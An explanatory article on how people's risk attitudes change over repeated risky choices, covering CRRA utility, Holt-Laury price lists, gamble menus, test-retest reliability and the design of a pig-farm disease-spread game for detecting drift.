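# Risk attitudes that change with experience in repeated decision games, and how averages can hide the change

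## Risk attitudes, repeated games and what counts as change

A person's risk attitude is how much expected payoff they will give up to avoid a risk, or to take one. Economists and psychologists infer it from choices, such as how much insurance someone buys or which of two lotteries a laboratory volunteer picks for real money. Many studies measure it only once, but farmers and investors face much the same risk repeatedly, and their choices may change with experience. Researchers look for such change by having people play one risky game for many rounds and tracking each player's choices. In *Temporal Evolution of Risk Behavior in a Disease Spread Simulation*, Langle-Chimal, Merrill and colleagues (2023) tracked 1,095 people over 32 rounds as they decided how much to pay to protect a pig farm from infection.

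### Expected value, risk aversion and the number r

Suppose a lottery pays $16 if a coin lands heads and $4 if it lands tails. Its expected value is the sum of each prize times its probability, ½ × $16 + ½ × $4 = $10, which is also the average payoff over a very long run of tosses. Given a choice between the lottery and a sure $10, a risk-neutral person is indifferent, a risk-averse person takes the sure $10, and a risk-seeking person takes the lottery.

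A risk-averse person's certainty equivalent for the lottery is the sure amount that they would find exactly as good as the lottery. If it is $9, the person is willing to give up $1 of expected payoff to avoid the risk, and economists call that dollar the risk premium. As Eckel (2019) points out in *Measuring individual risk preferences*, people can show risk aversion in this sense only by accepting lower expected earnings.

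Researchers can find a person's certainty equivalent by asking for a selling price. According to EconPort's *Experimental testing of Risk Aversion*, a page of an online economics handbook, the economists Kachelmeier and Shehata asked students in Beijing for the lowest price at which they would sell a lottery, then had them draw a card with an amount on it. If the amount was at least the stated price, the student received it; if not, the student played the lottery. Because the stated price determines whether the student sells but not the amount received, students do best by stating their true minimum. Eckel warns that people may miss this and overstate their price, as they would at the start of a negotiation.

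To compare people across different lotteries, economists need a formula. The standard one, as O'Donoghue and Somerville (2018), in *Modeling Risk Aversion in Economics*, explain, is expected utility: people weigh the usefulness of each prize rather than its dollar amount, and each further dollar is worth a little less to them than the one before. The most widely used version is the constant-relative-risk-aversion function,

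u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r),

with the natural logarithm, ln x, taking its place when r is exactly 1. A value of zero for r means risk neutrality, a positive value risk aversion and a negative value risk seeking. "Constant relative" means that multiplying every prize by the same number leaves the person's choices as they were.

Suppose r = 0.5. Then u(x) is 2√x, so the $16 prize has a utility of 8, the $4 prize has a utility of 4, and the coin toss has an average utility of 6. A sure $9 also has a utility of 6, so this is the person who gives up a dollar. At r = 1 the certainty equivalent falls to $8, and at r = 2 to $6.40. At r = −1 it is about $11.66, more than the lottery pays on average.

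Researchers usually work backwards from choices to r. Wakker (2008), in *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family*, gives the example of someone who values 19 years of life for certain as much as an even chance of 50 years or 10. Combined with two more answers of the same kind, this gives a best-fitting r of 1.52. (Wakker uses r for the exponent, so his figure is −0.52; readers comparing papers need to check which convention each one follows.) He also cautions against equating r with risk attitude, since people may misweigh probabilities as well as value money unevenly. O'Donoghue and Somerville likewise stress that several other models can produce risk aversion. It is safest to treat r as a summary of a person's choices in one kind of task.

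### Price lists and gamble menus

Asking for prices has an awkward flaw. People tend to demand a lot for a lottery they own and offer little for one they do not, so the same person can look risk-seeking as a seller and risk-averse as a buyer. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, avoided the problem by asking for choices instead. Their price list has ten rows, each with a safer option A and a riskier option B. The prizes stay the same all the way down while the chance of the larger prize rises from 10% to 100%. These are six of the rows:

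| Row | Option A (safer) | Option B (riskier) | Expected payoff of A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% $2.00, 90% $1.60 | 10% $3.85, 90% $0.10 | $1.17 |
| 4 | 40% $2.00, 60% $1.60 | 40% $3.85, 60% $0.10 | $0.16 |
| 5 | 50% $2.00, 50% $1.60 | 50% $3.85, 50% $0.10 | −$0.18 |
| 6 | 60% $2.00, 40% $1.60 | 60% $3.85, 40% $0.10 | −$0.51 |
| 7 | 70% $2.00, 30% $1.60 | 70% $3.85, 30% $0.10 | −$0.85 |
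| 10 | $2.00 for certain | $3.85 for certain | −$1.85 |

The participant picks A or B in every row, and the experimenter then draws one row at random and plays it for money. A risk-neutral person picks A in the first four rows and B from row 5 on. A person with r = 0.5 picks A in the first six rows, because A has the higher expected utility in row 6 (2.71 against 2.61 for B) but the lower one in row 7 (2.74 against 2.94). The two extra safe choices lower the expected payoff by 18 cents if row 5 is drawn and by 51 cents if row 6 is drawn.

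The measure is the number of safe choices, and each count corresponds to a range of r. Four safe choices imply an r between −0.15 and 0.15, five between 0.15 and 0.41, six between 0.41 and 0.68, and seven between 0.68 and 0.97. At these small stakes, about two-thirds of Holt and Laury's participants made more than four safe choices.

A player makes only one decision in a gamble menu, a method the economists Eckel and Grossman developed from earlier work by Binswanger. Eckel gives a version with six coin tosses: $10 for certain, $8 or $14, $6 or $18, $4 or $22, $2 or $26, and nothing or $28. The expected values are $10, $11, $12, $13, $14 and $14. Each gamble is riskier than the one before and has a higher expected value, except the last, which only adds risk. Someone who picks $6 or $18 gives up $2 of expected value, compared with the last two gambles, for a narrower spread.

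Gamble menus are easier to understand than price lists, but coarser. At r = 0.5, the certainty equivalent of the $6-or-$18 gamble is about half a cent higher than that of the next riskier gamble, and the $6-or-$18 gamble remains the best choice until r reaches roughly 0.84. A player whose r rose from 0.55 to 0.8 would therefore pick the same gamble every time, while one whose r fell from 0.51 to 0.49 would switch. Price lists have the same problem, though their steps are somewhat finer. Crosetto and Filippin (2013), in *A Theoretical and Experimental Appraisal of Five Risk Elicitation Methods*, also point out that the common five-gamble menu stops at the gamble with the highest expected value, so risk-neutral and risk-seeking people choose the same row. In their data, about a fifth of participants were risk-neutral or risk-seeking. The price list covers that range but, according to Eckel,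 requires a better grasp of probability, and the resulting errors can bias the measure as well as add noise.

### What repetition adds

In a single price list or menu, a participant decides before seeing any results. A repeated game lets the player see the result of each round before choosing again. If the rules leave the odds vague, those results are also evidence about the odds. Earnings may accumulate from round to round, and a choice in round 20 may partly reflect habit, boredom, or a wish to balance out earlier rounds.

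Repeated games also help the researcher. Two measurements from the same person can differ for many reasons, but with thirty, the researcher may be able to see whether the differences follow a trend.

Still, a difference between early and late choices does not by itself show that a player's attitude to risk has changed. The player with r = 0.5 in the earlier example would sell the $16-or-$4 lottery for $9 in round 1, but might ask a different price by round 20. The table shows what an observer would conclude from the new price if they assumed even odds and ignored past winnings.

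| What has happened by round 20 | Price asked | r the observer infers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $9.00 | 0.5 |
| Changed preference: the player's r is now 1 | $8.00 | 1 |
| Changed belief: the player puts the chance of $16 at 30% | $6.76 | 1.7 |
| Changed situation: the player counts $100 of earlier winnings | $9.92 | 0.04 |
| Choice noise: the player names a price 50 cents too high | $9.50 | 0.25 |

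The player's taste for risk changes only in the changed-preference row. The largest apparent shift towards caution comes from a player whose taste for risk is unchanged but who now thinks the coin is unfavourable.

Experimenters can try to remove the influence of beliefs. In *Risk preferences and economic shocks*, Dorlöchter and Amann held participants' expectations of risk and return fixed, so that only a loss of wealth could affect them, and found no significant effect on risk preference. Beliefs are much harder to hold fixed in a game where players have to judge for themselves how likely an infection is.

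Changes in the situation are easier to see, if someone records them. When Holt and Laury multiplied the prizes by 20 and paid them in cash, 84 of 150 participants made more safe choices than before and only 20 made fewer. (This also counts against the constant-relative-risk-aversion formula, which predicts that scaling the prizes changes nothing, so values of r are best compared at similar stakes.) The response lasted only as long as the high stakes. Once the small prizes returned, the average went back to 5.3 safe choices, close to the original 5.2. The level of danger can have a similar effect. Of the five conditions that Langle-Chimal and colleagues varied, only the contagion rate had a significant overall effect on how much protection players bought. Someone who buys protection when contagion is high and skips it when contagion is low may be following one unchanging rule.

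Accumulated earnings are more likely to mislead, because they tend to grow with the round number and so can be mistaken for an effect of experience. It is unsettled whether players add these earnings to the prizes on offer, so a researcher cannot assume that they have no effect on choices. Holt and Laury found that winnings from the high-stakes list had almost no effect on later choices. But Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017) tested, in college students, the common assumption that small-stakes risk aversion holds at every level of laboratory wealth, and firmly rejected it.

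That leaves choice noise, the variation that remains when neither the options nor the attitude has changed. Bruner cites three earlier studies, by Hey and Orme, by Ballinger and Wilcox and by Loomes and colleagues, all of which found that the same person gives different answers when asked again. Holt and Laury model this by making choices probabilistic. With U_A and U_B for the expected utilities of the two options, the chance of picking A is

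U_A^(1/μ) / (U_A^(1/μ) + U_B^(1/μ)),

where μ measures the noise. As μ approaches zero the better option always wins, and as it grows the choice turns into a coin flip. Put μ at 0.1, a little below the 0.134 that they estimated from their paid treatments, and a risk-neutral person picks the wrong option in row 4 about 28% of the time. Two sittings would disagree on that row alone in four cases out of ten.

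Their participants' choices did vary in much this way. Between the first and the last small-stakes list, almost half of those who had faced the large prizes kept the same number of safe choices. About as many shifted by one choice, with nearly equal numbers moving up and down, and very few shifted further. Crosetto and Filippin report wider swings in a task where players collect boxes for money, knowing that one box in a hundred hides a bomb that wipes out their earnings. Over five repetitions, only about 30% of players stayed within a band of ten boxes, but the average choice did not differ significantly from that of people who played once. Crosetto and Filippin call most of this behaviour erratic and suggest that players may vary their choices to escape boredom, since doing so costs them little.

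### Drift

Drift is a lasting change in a player's risk-taking over rounds that is not explained by chance or by changes in the situation, such as in stakes, contagion rates or earnings. It includes changes in both preferences and beliefs, because either can alter the player's later choices, and researchers often cannot tell from the choices alone which one changed. A player who takes less risk for one round after a painful loss and then returns to normal has not drifted.

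A player without drift is stable, however much their individual choices vary. This definition is narrower than the one used in psychology, where a stable trait is one on which people largely keep their rank relative to others, as Schildberg-Hörisch explains in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* (2018). If every player in a game became more cautious by the same amount, their ranking would stay the same, but they would all have drifted.

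Drift is also easy to miss because a group's average can stay the same while its members change in opposite directions. Langle-Chimal and colleagues found one set of players who bought more protection over the rounds and another who bought less, and both sets had the same median number of infections, five. A change in the average can also hide individuals who changed in the opposite direction. In an earlier pig-farm experiment, *Decision-making in Livestock Biosecurity Practices amidst Environmental and Social Uncertainty* (2018), about 20% of participants cut their spending on protection in response to a treatment that raised average spending.

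## What experiments with repeated risky choices have found

Experience with a risky choice changes what many people choose, but the direction differs between experiments. People who played the same gambles repeatedly mostly came to take more risk. Those who faced a series of different lotteries became more cautious, and the less they had known about the odds and prizes at the start, the more they later avoided gambles with widely spread prizes. Where researchers counted individuals, a large share did not change at all.

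### How stable risk measures are

Random noise in choices is enough to make a person's early and late choices differ, so a designer needs to know how large that difference usually is. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which pools 33 long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference. Some measures ask people how willing they are to take risks ("propensity"), some ask about risky habits ("frequency"), and some have people perform a task, such as choosing between lotteries ("behavioural").

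For each measure, the researchers correlated people's earlier scores with their later ones and fitted a curve that separates random error from real change over the years. The curve gives the measure's reliability, the share of the variance between people that is not random error.

| Kind of measure | Example | Average reliability | Lowest and highest by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | How willing are you to take risks? | 0.61 | 0.52 (work) to 0.66 (recreation) |
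| Frequency | How many drinks did you have last week? | 0.60 | 0.18 (ethical conduct) to 0.91 (smoking) |
| Behavioural | Share of risky choices in a lottery task | 0.25 | 0.21 (insurance) to 0.33 (investment) |

A reliability of 0.25 means that three-quarters of the variance in scores is random error. If a large group completed such a task twice on the same day, and nobody's attitude changed in between, the two sets of scores would correlate at only about 0.25. The people who looked most cautious the first time would, on average, score three-quarters of the way back to the group's mean the second time, so they would seem to have grown bolder. The boldest people would likewise seem to have grown more cautious.

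Only 1,674 of the 74,264 correlations over time came from behavioural measures, so the estimate for them rests on much less evidence than the other two. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (Zhu, Shou and Smithson, 2025) cites work by Frey and colleagues in which eight behavioural tasks, repeated after six months, gave correlations between 0.29 and 0.63. Correlations may be higher within a single session because people remember what they chose.

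As one remedy, Zhu and colleagues suggest repeating a task and averaging the answers, so that random errors cancel out. If the errors are independent, averaging four sittings raises a reliability of 0.25 to 0.57, and averaging nine raises it to 0.75. But this assumes that people's risk attitudes stay the same. If some players' attitudes drift during a game, averaging over all the rounds removes the drift along with the random errors.

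Results from one task may also fail to carry over to another. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.20 between different behavioural measures. Random error lowers any such correlation, according to a standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of task 1 × reliability of task 2).

Two tasks with reliabilities of 0.25 and a true correlation of 0.8 would show a correlation of 0.2, so measurement error alone could explain the low figure. Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that it does, because reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. If they are right, a price list and a gamble menu partly measure different things, and experience could affect their results differently.

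### A price list repeated 200 times

In *Revisiting risk aversion*, Ert and Haruvy (2017) had people complete the Holt–Laury price list 200 times on a computer. Participants saw their payoff after every repetition and were paid for one repetition drawn at random. Over the session, their choices moved from risk aversion to risk neutrality. Ert and Haruvy show that a simple model of adaptation reproduces this pattern.

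Row 5 of the standard list illustrates how adaptation could do this. In that row, the riskier option is worth about 18 cents more on average than the safer one. Suppose a player comes to favour whichever option has paid more on average so far. (This rule is an illustration, not Ert and Haruvy's own model.) If the computer draws one of the ten rows each time, row 5 comes up about 20 times in 200 repetitions. After seeing both options played 20 times, about 65% of such players would find that the riskier one had paid more on average. In row 6, where the difference is 51 cents, about 88% would.

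A player with r = 0.5, who starts with safe choices in both rows, would therefore probably abandon them and end up choosing much as a risk-neutral person does, without calculating expected values or valuing money any differently. But by luck, roughly a third of these players would see the safer option ahead in row 5 and have no reason to switch, so identical players would end up with different scores.

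Ert and Haruvy leave open whether a modest amount of experience can change people's risk preferences or answers to the price list reflect something other than risk preference. If the second is true, people's first answers would be the least informative, which would be a problem for anyone who measures risk attitude with a single price list.

### A gamble menu before and after practice

A price list is fairly hard to understand, so some of the shift could come from people learning how the task works. An experiment in Santa Barbara, California, in early 2022 used a simpler task, a gamble menu with six rows. Each of the 99 participants picked one row, and that gamble paid its higher or lower prize depending on whether the total of two dice was even or odd. Each point was worth 15 cents. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, later repeated the design in Italy.

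| Row | Prizes (points) | Expected value | First choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 for certain | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | 24 or 36 | 30 | 11 |
| 3 | 20 or 44 | 32 | 33 |
| 4 | 16 or 52 | 34 | 18 |
| 5 | 12 or 60 | 36 | 17 |
| 6 | 2 or 66 | 34 | 14 |

Row 6 has a lower expected value than row 5, so only a risk-seeking person should want it. After this first choice, participants made 24 unpaid practice rolls. The experimenters assigned the row in advance for half of these, so that everyone rolled twice for each gamble, and participants chose freely for the other half. Participants rolled real dice and wrote down each result and what it would have paid. They then chose a row again, and a final roll determined whether the first or last choice counted for money.

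Of the 99 participants, 45 picked the same row again, 36 moved to a riskier row and 18 to a safer one. If people who changed were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this lopsided towards risk would occur only about 1% of the time. The mean row rose only slightly, from 3.72 to 3.96, even though more than half the group had changed rows. First and last choices correlated at 0.546, well above the reliability Bagaïni and colleagues found for behavioural tasks, though the choices were made less than an hour apart.

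Part of the movement could be explained by people choosing less randomly over time. Someone who picks a row at random averages 3.5, while someone who wants the highest expected value picks row 5. If people who prefer row 5 make many mistakes at first and fewer later, their average row rises even though their preference hasn't changed. The same can happen on a price list, where random choice averages five safe choices and a risk-neutral person makes four. *Repeated experience and consistent risk preferences* (2023) found that choices in both tasks do become less noisy with repetition. Most changes went in one direction, but this therefore does not prove that attitudes changed.

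People changed their rows in much the same way whether their practice rolls had been mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable. This counts somewhat against the idea that participants were adapting to payoffs, but the test is weak. In 24 fair rolls, about 70% of people get between 10 and 14 favourable results, so few participants had been very lucky or unlucky. There was also no money at stake in the practice rolls.

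The experimenters also asked participants why they had changed or kept their choice. Of the 54 who changed, 20 wrote that they had learned something about the task or about their own preferences. Eighteen of those 20 had moved to a riskier row, a higher rate than among the others who changed. Some of the remaining answers had little to do with risk attitude. Several people had picked different rows to spread their risk, although only one choice would count, and others expected the dice to continue or reverse a streak. A few had noticed that row 5 paid best on average but still moved to a safer one.

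In a survey after the experiment, 23 of 74 respondents did not recognise row 5 of the menu as the gamble with the highest expected value, and 15 of those 23 named row 6. Some choices that looked risk-seeking may therefore have come from people trying to earn the most on average. Participants who got nothing right on a short reasoning quiz with tempting wrong answers moved to safer rows on average, from about 3.5 to 3.0, while those with higher scores moved to riskier ones.

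Men and women changed rows at nearly the same rate, 20 of 38 men and 34 of 61 women. They differed more in direction, with 16 of the 20 men moving to a riskier row compared with 20 of the 34 women. The difference between men and women was largest among people who began with row 1 or 2, where all five men left those rows and nine of the 12 women kept their first gamble. But the evidence for a gender difference in direction is weak, because with so few people a gap in direction this wide would arise by chance about one time in nine.

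Everyone in Santa Barbara did the practice rolls, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened if people had simply chosen twice. An investment study by Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2015) compared people who sampled possible returns in a simulation with people who only read a description of the same product. Those who used the simulation understood the risks better and then chose riskier products with higher expected returns. Those who read the description reached a similar allocation, but only after several investment periods. Simulated experience seems to have sped up a change that ordinary repetition would have brought anyway.

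### Early uncertainty and later caution

Studies often find that people take fewer risks after living through an economic crisis or a war. They may have become more risk-averse, or they may have learned that bad events are more likely than they thought. Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Past experience of uncertainty affects risk aversion*, tried to separate these explanations in a laboratory in Maastricht. Most of their 508 participants made 32 choices between a lottery and a sure amount of money, while a control group of 32 people made only the last 16. Those last 16 choices were of the same kind for everyone, and the screen showed all the prizes and odds.

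The other groups differed only in the first 16 periods. In those periods most participants repeatedly faced one lottery, whose prizes ranged from a loss of €20 (one chance in a thousand) to a gain of €14 and included a chocolate bar. One group saw all the prizes and their odds, another saw all the prizes but no odds, and a third saw only the four largest prizes and no odds. The remaining prizes appeared on the third group's screens one at a time, in periods 6, 11 and 16, or earlier if a participant drew one. The experimenters had warned this group that prizes might be missing.

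In the second half, the three groups chose the lottery 9.6, 9.2 and 8.9 times out of 16 on average. These averages are close, but the groups differed in which lotteries they chose. The table gives the chance of choosing a lottery worth €1 more on average than the sure amount, calculated from the regression in Mengel and colleagues. The spread is the standard deviation of the lottery's prizes.

| What participants saw in the first half | Spread of €2 | Spread of €7 |
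|---|---|---|
| All prizes and odds | 80% | 46% |
| All prizes, no odds | 83% | 33% |
| Some prizes, no odds | 87% | 28% |

People who had started with less information took narrow lotteries slightly more often than the others did, and wide ones much less often. The difference reversed at a spread of roughly €3.80, the spread of the lottery in the first half. All three groups responded equally to a lottery's expected value, so uncertainty seems to have changed only how much a lottery's spread put them off.

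The groups differed even more in the final eight periods than over the whole second half, so the effect was probably not just a brief reaction to surprise. It also did not depend on bad news. When Mengel and colleagues replaced the hidden loss of €20 with a gain of €20 for another group, those participants also grew wary of wide lotteries. Participants in a separate group had full information but faced a first lottery with much more variance, and they behaved like the original full-information group. Missing information therefore seems to matter more than exposure to risk itself.

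The design has two weaknesses. The experimenters ran the three main treatments one after another to stop participants from telling later ones what to expect. As a result, any difference between early and late participants would look like an effect of information. The experimenters also had no record of anyone's risk attitude before the first period, so they could compare groups but could not identify which individuals changed.

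Participants in all three groups also chose the lottery less often as the second half went on. Mengel and colleagues estimate that someone with a 60% chance of taking a given lottery in period 17 would have had a 44% chance of taking a similar one in period 32. Participants may have become more cautious, but everyone saw the lotteries in the same order, so the decline could also have occurred because the later lotteries were less attractive in some way that the regression does not capture.

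### Why the experiments disagree on direction

The Maastricht results do not fit a natural explanation for the move towards risk, which is that experience teaches people which gambles pay best on average. Nearly every lottery in the second half was worth more than the sure amount, by about €1 on average, so a risk-neutral person would have taken almost all of them. Participants were already taking fewer than that, and then took fewer still. One difference is that Ert and Haruvy's participants saw the same list 200 times, whereas those in Maastricht kept meeting new lotteries and so could not learn from repeated results how well a particular one paid.

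The experiments also differed in feedback, since participants in Maastricht saw the result of a lottery only if they chose it. Someone who retreats to the sure amount after a bad result then never finds out that it was bad luck, while someone who keeps playing after a good result eventually gets a more accurate picture. Early bad luck therefore has a longer effect than early good luck, which can push a group towards caution. In Santa Barbara, everyone had to roll twice for every row, including the ones they would have avoided. Those practice rolls were also unpaid, so a bad roll cost nothing, while any period in Maastricht could be the one that counted. Neither experiment varied these features, so their influence is a conjecture.

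Risk attitudes may also depend on whether people read the odds or learn them by playing. In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, participants chose between sure amounts and even-odds gambles. With gains, they were risk-averse when they had read a description of the gamble but risk-seeking when they had learned about it from results. With losses, the pattern was the opposite. *Contextual influences on risk-taking in children and adults* found no such difference. When the risky and safe options were worth the same on average, adults were roughly risk-neutral whichever way they had learned the odds. They took more risks when the experimenters offered several risky options at once than when they offered only one.

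The distinction between gains and losses could reconcile some of these results. *Social hierarchy influences monkeys' risky decisions* reports that monkeys that had completed more trials were closer to risk neutrality, being less risk-averse with gains and less risk-seeking with losses. The comparison is between different monkeys, so those that played more may have differed from the start. But if people learn in the same way, they would grow bolder in a game about winning money and could grow more cautious in a game about avoiding losses, such as infections on a farm.

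Chance probably accounts for some of the disagreement. When Caferra and colleagues repeated the Santa Barbara design with the same menu, they found no systematic shift in either direction. A designer who expects players to grow bolder should therefore use a two-tailed test, which allows for change either way. This raises the p-value for the overall distribution of choices in Santa Barbara from 0.05 to 0.10.

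## Designing a game in which change can be seen

A game can reveal a change in players' risk attitudes only if they make the same kind of choice many times, under comparable conditions early and late in the game. The pig-farm game meets the first requirement, since each player plays 32 rounds. The second is harder to meet because the danger varies from round to round and the score that researchers use depends partly on luck.

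### The rules of the pig-farm game

A group at the University of Vermont built the game around porcine epidemic diarrhoea virus, a deadly pig disease that spreads quickly between farms. The player manages one of 50 farms placed at random on a map, and the computer runs the other 49. Each round represents one outbreak and lasts up to six monthly turns. One of the computer's farms is infected at the start, and the disease spreads more easily to nearby farms than to distant ones.

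The player's farm begins each round without protection. On each turn, the player can pay $1,000 in game money to raise protection by one level, from none to low, then medium, then high. Full protection costs $3,000 and takes at least three turns. It lasts until the end of the round and makes infection less likely, but not impossible. If the farm catches the disease, the player loses $25,000 and the round ends immediately. The next round starts with a new map and a new outbreak, and only the player's earnings carry over.

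Langle-Chimal and colleagues vary five settings, each with two versions: the contagion rate, the average protection on the other farms, how many farms hide their protection level, how many hide whether they have the disease, and whether a gauge or a verbal message conveys the risk. Each player plays all 32 resulting treatments in a random order. Players receive $1 in real money for every $50,000 they earn in the game, so an infection costs them 50 cents and each level of protection costs two cents.

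Most of the 1,095 players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but 50 were farm professionals recruited at a pork industry fair. *Using experimental gaming simulations to elicit risk mitigation behavioral strategies* (Clark, Merrill and colleagues, 2020) reports that the professionals played a version with one contagion rate throughout and earned $1 for every $12,000 of game money. They therefore could not respond to changes in contagion, and they had about four times as much real money at stake as the Mechanical Turk workers.

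### When protection pays

Since an infection costs $25,000, a $1,000 level of protection pays for itself on average if it cuts the chance of infection by at least 4 percentage points (1,000/25,000). Full protection pays for itself if it cuts the chance by at least 12 points. Clark and colleagues estimated the chances of infection by running several hundred simulated rounds at each level. The table adds the average cost of each choice, which is the price of the protection plus $25,000 times the chance of infection.

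| Protection | Infection, low contagion | Average cost | Infection, high contagion | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | $1,750 | 41.8% | $10,450 |
| Low | 4.2% | $2,050 | 41.1% | $11,275 |
| Medium | 4.2% | $3,050 | 33.2% | $10,300 |
| High | 1.6% | $3,400 | 19.3% | $7,825 |

A risk-neutral player who knew these odds would buy no protection when contagion is low, because even full protection cuts the chance of infection by only 5.4 percentage points. When contagion is high, the same player would buy full protection, which cuts the chance of infection by 22.5 percentage points. Clark and colleagues call players who follow this pattern opportunists.

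Players who judge each level separately can go wrong. At high contagion, the first level cuts the chance of infection by less than one percentage point, so on its own it looks like a waste of money, but the third cuts it by almost 14. These estimates are rough, because with 300 simulated rounds per level, the difference between two of the high-contagion figures would have a standard error of about four percentage points.

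The thresholds also depend on what an infected player loses, and the published descriptions differ. Langle-Chimal and colleagues write that each round provides $25,000 and that an infection takes $25,000 away. In Clark and colleagues' formula, a round is worth $15,000, and an infected player loses both that amount and the $25,000. The larger loss lowers the threshold for the first level to about 2.5 points, so low protection is narrowly the best choice when contagion is low.

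Neither description matches the recorded profits. A player who bought full protection in every round and had four infections would finish with $604,000 under the first description and $236,000 under the second. The median in the most cautious group was $149,000. The thresholds of 4 and 12 points come from the first description, so they are best treated as approximate.

Players do not know the odds in the table. They see the contagion rate, but must estimate their own chance of infection from the map, which may hide much of the information they need. Suppose two risk-neutral players both estimate a 40% chance of infection without protection. If one thinks full protection would lower that to 20% and the other thinks 30%, the first should buy and the second should not.

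Differences in risk attitude may matter much less. Suppose a player has $100,000 of accumulated earnings, counts those earnings when choosing, and faces a 40% chance of infection. Under the constant-relative-risk-aversion formula, full protection is worth buying if it cuts that chance by at least 11.8 percentage points for a player with r = 0.5, or 11.4 points for a player with r = 2. Both thresholds are close to the 12 points for a risk-neutral player.

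Risk aversion can even make protection less attractive. If the player with r = 0.5 has only $5,000, the threshold rises to 13.2 points. This happens because protection reduces the chance of a loss but not its size, so someone who pays for it and still catches the disease ends up worse off than if they had not paid. A player who spends more on protection is therefore playing more cautiously, but does not necessarily dislike risk more.

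### The caution score

Langle-Chimal and colleagues measure each round with the caution score:

ρ = final protection level / number of chances to buy.

The protection level runs from 0 (none) to 3 (high). Each turn counts as one chance to buy until the player reaches high protection or the round ends. The score runs from 0 for a player who never buys to 1 for a player who buys at every chance.

The table compares the caution score with the average protection level over all the turns played, a rating Clark and colleagues use. They calculate it over many rounds, but it can be used for a single round too. Its highest possible value is 2.5, because protection takes three turns to build.

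| What happens in the round | Caution score | Average protection level |
|---|---|---|
| Buys on turns 1, 2 and 3, no infection | 3/3 = 1 | 2.5 |
| Buys on turns 1, 3 and 5, no infection | 3/5 = 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Buys on turn 1 only, no infection | 1/6 = 0.17 | 1.0 |
| Buys on turn 1 only, infection after turn 2 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Buys on turns 1 and 2, infection after turn 2 | 2/2 = 1 | 1.5 |

The third and fourth players make the same choices, but the fourth has a caution score three times as high because an infection cut the round short. Early infection can also lower the score. Someone who waits and then buys on turns 4, 5 and 6 scores 0.5 if the farm stays healthy, but 0 if the disease arrives after turn 3. The average protection level has a similar problem, since the last player in the table buys as fast as the first but gets a much lower rating.

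Langle-Chimal and colleagues state that there are never fewer than 3 chances. This cannot be right for a round that ends after one or two turns, unless they set a minimum they do not describe. With such a minimum, the fourth player would score 0.33 and the last player 0.67, even though the last player bought at every opportunity and should score 1 by the researchers' own account.

The distortion is probably modest overall. Clark and colleagues collected 182,124 decisions from 1,000 online players, an average of 5.7 turns per round, so infections removed only about 5% of the possible turns. But infections are much more common when contagion is high, so most of the distortion occurs in those rounds and may account for part of the measured effect of contagion on the score.

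Researchers can avoid the problem by looking only at the first turn. No player's farm can be infected before that turn, so every player makes that decision in every round. But a yes-or-no choice carries less information than the full score. Researchers can also adjust statistically for the length of the round. *Decision-making in Livestock Biosecurity Practices amidst Environmental and Social Uncertainty* does this by accounting for the last month in which each player could still make a useful decision.

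### Repeating the same round early and late

Shuffling the treatments keeps their order from biasing averages over many players, because each treatment is equally likely to come early or late, but the order can still distort comparisons within one player. Sixteen of the 32 rounds have high contagion, and in about 29% of random orders at least ten of those fall in the same half of the game. An opportunist who got ten of them in the first half and six in the second would buy much less protection in the second half and seem to have grown bolder.

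A designer can put the same number of high-contagion rounds in each half of the game and shuffle the order within each half. Better still, the designer can include anchor rounds, which are identical rounds that every player plays both early and late. No treatment appears twice in the pig-farm game, so the researchers cannot compare a player's early and late choices in the same situation. Holt and Laury could make this comparison because they repeated their small-stakes list.

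An anchor round should repeat the treatment, the map and the random numbers that drive the disease, because a nearby outbreak is more alarming than a distant one. Players might recognise the map, so the designer can mirror it the second time, which leaves all the distances unchanged. Results from a single pair of anchor rounds would be too noisy to show much about one person, so four early and four late would be a sensible minimum. Those eight rounds take up a quarter of a 32-round game, leaving fewer for testing other treatments.

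Anchor rounds should not come at the start, when players are still getting used to the game. Langle-Chimal and colleagues left the first round out of part of their analysis of decision times because everyone took much longer over it. Players in the earlier pig-farm experiment had two practice rounds first.

The final round is also a poor place for an anchor. In *Myopic Loss Aversion under Ambiguity and Gender Effects*, Iturbe-Ormaetxe, Ponti and Tomás had students bet on repeated lotteries. The students staked about 14 percentage points more of their money in their last decision, possibly because people who are behind see it as their last chance to break even.

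### How often players see results

In the pig-farm game, players learn the result of every round before they begin the next, but a game can also show results in blocks. *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods* (Gneezy and Potters, 1997) introduced the standard test for comparing the two. Players receive a fresh sum of money in each of nine rounds and decide how much of it to bet. They have a one-third chance of winning two and a half times their bet, and otherwise they lose it. Some players bet and see the result in every round, while others set one bet for three rounds and then see all three results together.

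People who play in blocks usually bet more. The common explanation is myopic loss aversion, meaning that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains and judge results over short periods. A single bet loses two times out of three, but three bets together lose money only if all three fail, which happens about 30% of the time. Players who look only at the total for three rounds therefore see far fewer losses.

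Some later studies failed to find the effect, particularly with more realistic returns. But *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking* (Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger, 2024) tested it with much larger samples and found it in every condition tested. It also appears when players do not know the odds, as in the pig-farm game. When Iturbe-Ormaetxe and colleagues hid the chance of winning, players bet 36.1% of their money if they saw results every round and 56.7% if they saw them in blocks.

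With blocks, players get results less often and make fewer decisions. *Myopic Loss Aversion* (Bellemare, Krause and colleagues, 2004) separates these two changes by adding a group of students who set their bets for three rounds at a time but saw each result as it came. The table shows the average share of the money that each group bet.

| Results shown | Bet set for | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 7–9 | All rounds |
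|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | One round | 56.6% | 61.4% | 59.5% |
| Every round | Three rounds | 50.9% | 70.6% | 61.4% |
| Every three rounds | Three rounds | 63.9% | 76.6% | 71.1% |

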